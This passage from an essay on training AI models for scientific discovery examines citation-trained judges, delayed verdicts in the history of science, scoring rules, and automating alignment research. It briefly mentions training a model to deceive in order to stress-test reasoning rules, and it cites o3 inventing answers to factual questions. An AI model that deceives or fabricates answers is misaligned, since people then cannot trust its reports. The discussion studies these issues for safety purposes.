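One defence of community verdicts is that science has no higher authority. If the evidence doesn't settle which idea to pursue, we have to rely on the judgment of competent people, and a prejudice is less likely to be shared by many of them than held by one. Tong and colleagues cite Hume, who argued in an essay on taste that a standard can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations also have an advantage over ratings, because researchers often cite a paper after using it in their own work.

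Critics can reply that Hume's judges had to be qualified, while a citation count includes everyone who publishes. Citations are also not independent of one another, since researchers often find a paper through other people's citations. A paper may draw attention because its topic is fashionable or its abstract is persuasive. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge model correctly favours a paper on an optimization algorithm, and the reasons it gives include the topic's relevance and how quickly the paper is likely to gather citations. It does not assess whether the algorithm does what the paper claims.

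Tong and colleagues' tests of transfer don't settle this dispute. Their citation-trained judge predicted review scores well, as we would expect if it had learned to recognize merit. It also predicted which papers had attracted more attention online, with 86.3 percent accuracy. They take this as further evidence of general scientific judgement, but we would expect the same result if the judge had learned to recognize what people like to talk about. To distinguish these hypotheses, we need to test the judge on cases where merit and popularity diverge, such as famous findings that later failed to replicate and good ideas that the community ignored for decades.

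The defence is strongest when the question is what to work on. A researcher choosing between projects has good reason to care whether others will find the result useful, and a model trained on 720,341 comparisons may predict this better than any one person. Even then, developers should expect the judge's accuracy to fall during training and regularly ask people to check the ideas it scores highly.

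The defence is much weaker when the question is which hypothesis to believe. A citation-trained judge comparing the three causal graphs for fatigue might well give the highest score to the one in which a gut bacterium causes the illness, because a paper with that conclusion would probably attract more interest. That would be a reason to test the hypothesis, but it would not make it more likely to be true. A developer could use the judge to reward a model for proposing a worthwhile trial. If someone then runs the trial, the developer could use its result to reward the model for choosing the right graph.

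## Theories whose verdict comes late or never

A drug trial that distinguishes between the three causal graphs might take a year. A developer could wait for the result or train on trials that have already finished. But a decisive test of some theories takes much longer to arrive, and some questions never get one. Evidence that arrives after training ends can't contribute to the reward.

### Waiting for a parallax

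In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that verifying a theory can take decades or centuries, and that the better theory often makes worse predictions at first. He is responding to people who expect AI to be especially good at science because science is verifiable and RLVR has worked well in mathematics and programming.

His main example is the sun-centred astronomy that Copernicus published in 1543. On Patel's account, it was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system and no simpler. Ptolemy had used the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet seems to turn at a constant rate. Copernicus disliked it because it broke the rule of uniform circular motion, and he had to add small circles to replace it. His theory's one clear advantage was that if the earth is a planet too, the other planets will automatically seem to stop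 and move backwards at times, whereas Ptolemy had to build this into his system.

Tycho Brahe's later system shared that advantage. In it, the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun. The sun, earth and planets have the same relative positions as in Copernicus's system, so both systems imply the same backward motions and phases of Venus. But only in Copernicus's system does the earth move, so only there should a nearby star shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. This effect is called parallax, and nobody measured it until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

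Historians would correct parts of this story. Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century tables of planetary positions and found that those based on Copernicus had errors about as large as those based on Ptolemy. He also found no good evidence for the popular claim that astronomers had kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system. Kuhn likewise thought that accuracy favoured neither system before Kepler. A reward for accuracy in 1543 would therefore have been roughly neutral between the two systems, rather than penalising Copernicus's.

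Astronomers had evidence that the earth moves before Bessel's measurement. In 1729, James Bradley reported that stars shift by up to 20 arcseconds in a yearly cycle. The earth's motion tilts the apparent direction of starlight, much as running makes vertical rain seem to slant. Brahe's stationary earth gave no reason to expect this shift. By then, most astronomers had already accepted that the earth moves, largely because Newton's physics explained Kepler's laws. So the verdict took 140 to 190 years, depending on which evidence we count, rather than 295, which is still too long to be useful for training a model.

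The missing parallax was also hard to interpret because Brahe's instruments were accurate to only about one arcminute, and the shift that Bessel later measured was about 0.3 arcseconds, or 200 times smaller. Copernicans replied that the stars must be extremely far away. They were right, but their reply looked like an excuse because no available test could check it. A verifier that penalized untestable explanations would have marked down the correct answer.

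Patel's other long example, from chemistry, is William Prout's 1815 proposal that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many elements fit well, but chlorine came out at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, which nobody could remove. They then suggested that the real unit was a fraction of a hydrogen atom, but better measurements gave 35.46, which made the fractions look less natural. About a century after Prout's proposal, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms with the same chemistry but different masses. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35 and one quarter a mass close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5.

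A pass-or-fail check on chlorine would have rejected Prout's hypothesis throughout that time. But in 1901, the physicist R. J. Strutt calculated that the chance of so many atomic weights falling so close to whole numbers by accident was only about 1 in 1,000. A reward based on all the atomic weights together could have favoured some version of the hypothesis before anyone knew about isotopes.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

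The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain when it is reasonable to persist with a theory in this kind of trouble. He thought we should judge research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core". Scientists protect this core and revise the auxiliary assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only accommodate known facts.

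Patel imagines a case, very similar to one Lakatos described, in which a follower of Newton predicts an unseen planet and can't find it. They say the planet is too small for existing telescopes, then that a cloud of dust hides it, then that a magnetic field is disturbing the instruments. None of these moves is unreasonable in advance, because finding the planet, the dust or the field would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, as finding Neptune was. The programme looks degenerating only after a long series of failures, as with Vulcan.

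Software could do some of Lakatos's accounting by recording the new predictions that come with each revision and later counting how many came true. This would give a model credit for explanations that go beyond the anomaly they were meant to remove. But the count does not determine when to abandon a programme, so Lakatos's standard works best for assessing the past. Prout's programme degenerated for most of the nineteenth century and then recovered. Lakatos accepted that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit how badly it is doing. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody ever has to abandon a programme.

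Patel concludes that it is almost impossible to know in advance which programmes will be progressive, which seems too strong. A programme's record so far is some evidence about its future, even if a few programmes recover from a bad one. Patel's examples are also famous partly because their verdicts took so long. Scientists can sometimes settle a dispute with one kind of measurement, as in Laudan's case of the earth's shape.

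The delay can still distort training. If a developer rewards only hypotheses that someone can test within a month, the model will learn to propose hypotheses of that kind, even if nobody meant to encourage small ideas.

### General relativity without an error signal

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the difficulty starts before there is a theory to test. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, he argues by elimination that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity.

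Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational mass equals inertial mass, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a supposed planet, Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, he argues, because it needs premises. He grants that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could reach those assumptions.

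Einstein reached the most important of them, the equivalence principle, by imagining a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Dropped objects would seem to fall exactly as they do on earth, so Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks this "jump" depended on simulating a bodily experience, which language models can't do. He suggests training AI systems in interactive simulated worlds, where they could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and observe the result. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. On this account, they can't invent a cause that no text describes.

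The claim about the missing error, which matters most for automatic rewards, is overstated. Newcomb's figure for Mercury's excess motion was about twenty times his margin of error, so a program that compared the two would have reported a serious discrepancy. Einstein wrote in 1907 that he hoped to explain the discrepancy, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of his theory gave only 18 of the roughly 43 arcseconds per century. The final version gave the right figure. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could notice a conflict between existing theories, such as that between a constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time.

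These signals could have rewarded a model for preferring the final theory to the early version. They would not have led it to curved space-time, since Hall's altered exponent removed the same discrepancy. Zahavy seems right on this point, because an automatic reward can only reinforce an idea that the model has already produced.

### Replies about the body

Most of the published replies concern Zahavy's claim that the jump requires a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, answers with what he calls identity abduction, which means proposing that two structures from different fields are the same object and specifying how their parts correspond. He describes a model that was shown a figure from gravitational-wave research, proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the figure was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and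 then verified this.

Farmer points out that one case can refute a universal "cannot" but does not show how often models succeed. Identity abduction is convenient for training because a program may be able to check the proposed correspondence by deduction, without waiting for an experiment. For the same reason, it is closer to mathematics than to the choice between Copernicus and Brahe. The two mathematical structures can be equivalent even if neither describes the world correctly.

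Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarize another reply, in which Yong Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory, treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. This shows that the theory can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. But Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

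Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in discrete amounts. They argue that he did so because classical physics predicted an infinite amount of radiated energy, and that he used no bodily simulation. They seem right about the simulation, but historians give a different account of his motive. In October 1900, Planck learned of new measurements that contradicted the radiation formula he had been defending. He quickly found a formula that fitted them, then spent about two months looking for a derivation, which led him to discrete energies. The prediction of infinite energy became famous only later. If this is right, Planck had a clear error signal, which is encouraging for rewards based on data.

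Balani and Panda conclude that a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong has adverse physical consequences for it, and that a language model with fixed parameters faces none. This may hold for trained models, but it does not apply to training, because in reinforcement learning wrong answers change the parameters.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested one part of the jump, which is giving up a natural answer when the constraints exclude it. In the simplest problem, a hidden set lies between two known sets with one element each. Without further conditions, the natural answer is that the hidden set also has one element. The added conditions require an operation that moves some elements of the hidden set, returns them to their original places when repeated, and leaves the element linked to the first set in place. They also allow the hidden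 set at most three elements. The only solution, apart from the choice of names, is a set of three elements in which the operation swaps the other two.

On longer problems of this kind, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. With the conditions, all fourteen models together gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 attempts. So language models can readily abandon a default answer. But Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, and they note that Einstein's leap also raises the question of how a model would propose both itself.

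### Rewards that come before the verdict

Many theories make risky predictions long before anyone can settle whether the theories themselves are true. In 1629, Kepler announced that Mercury would cross the face of the sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi saw it happen. Astronomers confirmed general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight less than four years after Einstein completed the theory.

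AI systems have also proposed explanations that experiments supported. In 2025, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language models, how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. The microbiologists had already confirmed this in unpublished experiments, although they had published some of the clues. In the same year, Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, proposed treating a common cause of blindness by helping retinal cells clear debris. The glaucoma drug it suggested, ripasudil, had this effect on cells in the laboratory. These hypotheses are modest compared with Einstein's, but so are most hypotheses in science.

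An early test can also be a useful reward even if it is sometimes wrong, since random errors only weaken the learning signal. But the errors may be systematic. Suppose early tests favour the eventual winner 80 percent of the time for ordinary hypotheses, but only 30 percent of the time for hypotheses that overturn accepted theory, and that 1 task in 100 involves a hypothesis that overturns accepted theory. The tests are then right 79.5 percent of the time overall. But by the earlier formula, 2*a* − 1, the signal is 0.6 for the ordinary hypotheses and −0.4 for the revolutionary ones. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it will get better at most of science while learning to avoid the breakthroughs that Patel has in mind.

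A developer can avoid judging the theories at all by rewarding a model for choosing experiments that separate them. Suppose each of the three causal graphs for fatigue has a probability of 1/3. The uncertainty is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The anti-inflammatory trial, which separates all three, would remove all 1.58 bits. Removing the bacterium, which tests only the first graph, would remove

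$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits.}$$

A program can calculate these figures and give the reward as soon as the model proposes the experiment, before anyone has run it or knows which graph is true. But the figures depend on the list of rivals. With only Ptolemy and Copernicus on the list, observing the phases of Venus would seem to settle the matter. If we add Brahe, the phases still count against Ptolemy, but parallax becomes more useful to look for.

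### Scoring probabilities

A developer can also ask for probabilities instead of verdicts. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real degree of confidence. One example, based on the Brier score, gives a reward of

$$1-(q-o)^2,$$

where *q* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event really has probability *p*, the average reward is

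$$1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 0.5 earns 0.75, and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* points out that under the usual RLVR reward, by contrast, a model typically gets the same score for declining to answer as for answering wrongly, so it has nothing to lose by guessing. The post connects this with a result for OpenAI's o3, which invented answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people in one set, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor o1.

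GRPO can train a model to be overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 1, for an event that happens 70 percent of the time. When the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores higher and gets an advantage of +1. When it doesn't, that forecast gets −1. Its average advantage is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours it over the forecast of 0.7. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong. If the developer subtracts the mean but skips the division, the average advantage of the forecast of 1 becomes −0.045, and training favours the forecast of 0.7.

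The rule also needs a value for *o*. That value arrived on a known date for Kepler's prediction about Mercury, but a forecaster in 1600 would have waited several generations for a value for the claim that the earth moves. A developer could substitute expert opinion, but the forecaster would then score best by reporting the probability that the experts agree with the claim, rather than the probability that it is true. Scoring short-term predictions instead doesn't always help, because rival theories such as the three causal graphs can make the same predictions.

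### Old verdicts and human training

Another way to avoid the wait is to use disputes that have already been settled. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system only the knowledge available before it. The system then has to make the discovery itself. They intend this as a test, but a developer could also train a system on many smaller discoveries this way. Removing every trace of later knowledge would be hard, and the reward would rely on an answer key, with the usual drawbacks. But the key would record how each dispute ended rather than what people thought at the time.

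Human scientists also have to work without late verdicts. Copernicus died the year his book appeared, long before others confirmed that the earth orbits the sun. Scientists learn from textbook problems with known answers, experiments that fail within days and arguments with colleagues. Some of them then choose well among theories that won't be settled in their lifetimes. If good judgement transfers from quickly settled questions to slow ones in people, it may also transfer in models trained on quick verdicts.

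This is only a modest reason for hope, because we mostly remember the scientists whose hunches turned out well. Patel draws a different lesson from the history. Since nobody knows which programme will succeed, he wants individual AI scientists to have their own biases and hold to them stubbornly for decades. RLVR may work against this. Inspecting Intelligence describes evidence that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model finds over many attempts, though other researchers dispute this. Developers who want stubborn disagreement would probably have to preserve it deliberately, for instance by training several models with different priors.

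### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Some questions will never have an outcome to score. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed using checkable questions to find good methods of reasoning and then applying those methods to uncheckable ones. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether one would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side.
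2. Have AI models answer questions by following different sets of rules, with other models checking that they comply.
3. Find out which rules give the most accurate answers where people can know the answers.
4. Train a model to deceive while obeying the rules, and strengthen them until it fails.
5. Apply the surviving rules to the hard questions.

Shulman cites evidence that a single rule can make a large difference to how often studies replicate. In some fields, only about half of published studies do. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and he reports that these studies replicate about as well as they should.

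He also wants the set of rules to be small and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in it. Learning theory supports this requirement. If a set of rules involves 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. With 10,000 test questions, the earlier bound for a finite list of candidates guarantees that the chosen set is, on average, within about 6 percentage points of the best one on new questions of the same kind. With the same number of questions, the bound guarantees nothing for rules that take up a petabyte.

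The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this "the Carl plan" and describes a version in which the AI systems differ in how they rank the theoretical virtues and balance simplicity against fit. This version would address the problem of weighing Kuhn's values by using the weights that have worked best.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges an obvious objection, that the right methods may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions. For example, a preference for simple theories may work well in physics but badly in ethics. He replies that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that the answers are right. In the comments under the post on Forethought's website, a reader answers that we can also ask whether the methods are plausible in themselves, and adjust for how the uncheckable questions differ. Bentham's Bulldog suggests adding uncheckable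 questions whose answers we are already confident of. The reader asks what method we should use to decide which answers deserve that confidence.

The objection has the same structure as Goodman's riddle. One method might favour simple theories everywhere, while another favours them on checkable questions and complex theories on the rest. The two methods will always have identical records. But we would need a positive reason to take the second method seriously, just as we would for "grue". The possibility of such a method is not a strong objection on its own.

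Sometimes there is a positive reason, depending on why we can't check the question. If the evidence is lost or too expensive to collect, as with the cause of some ancient extinction, the question is otherwise much like ones we can check, and a method with a good record deserves some trust. But if two theories agree on all possible observations, the winning method's record provides no direct support for how it chooses between them, because the selection process rewarded methods for correct answers and no checkable answer depended on such choices. Akaike's criterion illustrates the danger, since it can favour a false theory for predicting well.

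### Can we verify a conceptual advance?

Someone has to think of an idea before anyone can test it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI could take over the work of making AI systems safe. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and he hopes this research will help with the rest, which he calls conceptual.

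In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter replies that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would presumably reproduce both. The commenter thinks the first experiment measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers had wrongly assumed that reabsorption cleared it. This is another example of Duhem's problem, in which nobody had noticed the auxiliary assumption.

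Carlsmith answers that it matters how we can evaluate an idea, not what kind of thinking produced it. Once someone suggests that the first figure measures something else, an experiment can probably test the suggestion. He says the same of relativity, a huge conceptual advance that people could evaluate by its predictions and by formal methods.

The commenter agrees that we can usually verify a missing idea once a model presents it. But we can't verify a model's answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks the same difficulty arises when we ask a model for a better network design, so companies will have commercial reasons to work on it. The commenter roughly agrees, but doubts that heavy reinforcement learning will solve it.

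Both of them seem right about the part they emphasize, and the commenter's worry is the bad-lot objection in another form.

A partial remedy is to plant known mistakes in sound analyses and reward the model for finding them. Suppose 30 percent of analyses contain a serious conceptual mistake, and the model finds 80 percent of such mistakes and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in an analysis, the probability that there is a mistake falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. But if the model finds 80 percent of the planted mistakes and only 20 percent of the natural ones, the probability falls only to about 26 percent, and a developer who relies on the planted mistakes will be far too confident. One reason to expect such a gap is that people can't plant kinds of mistake they don't recognize as mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you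 think* that human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks without clear criteria, so the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects.
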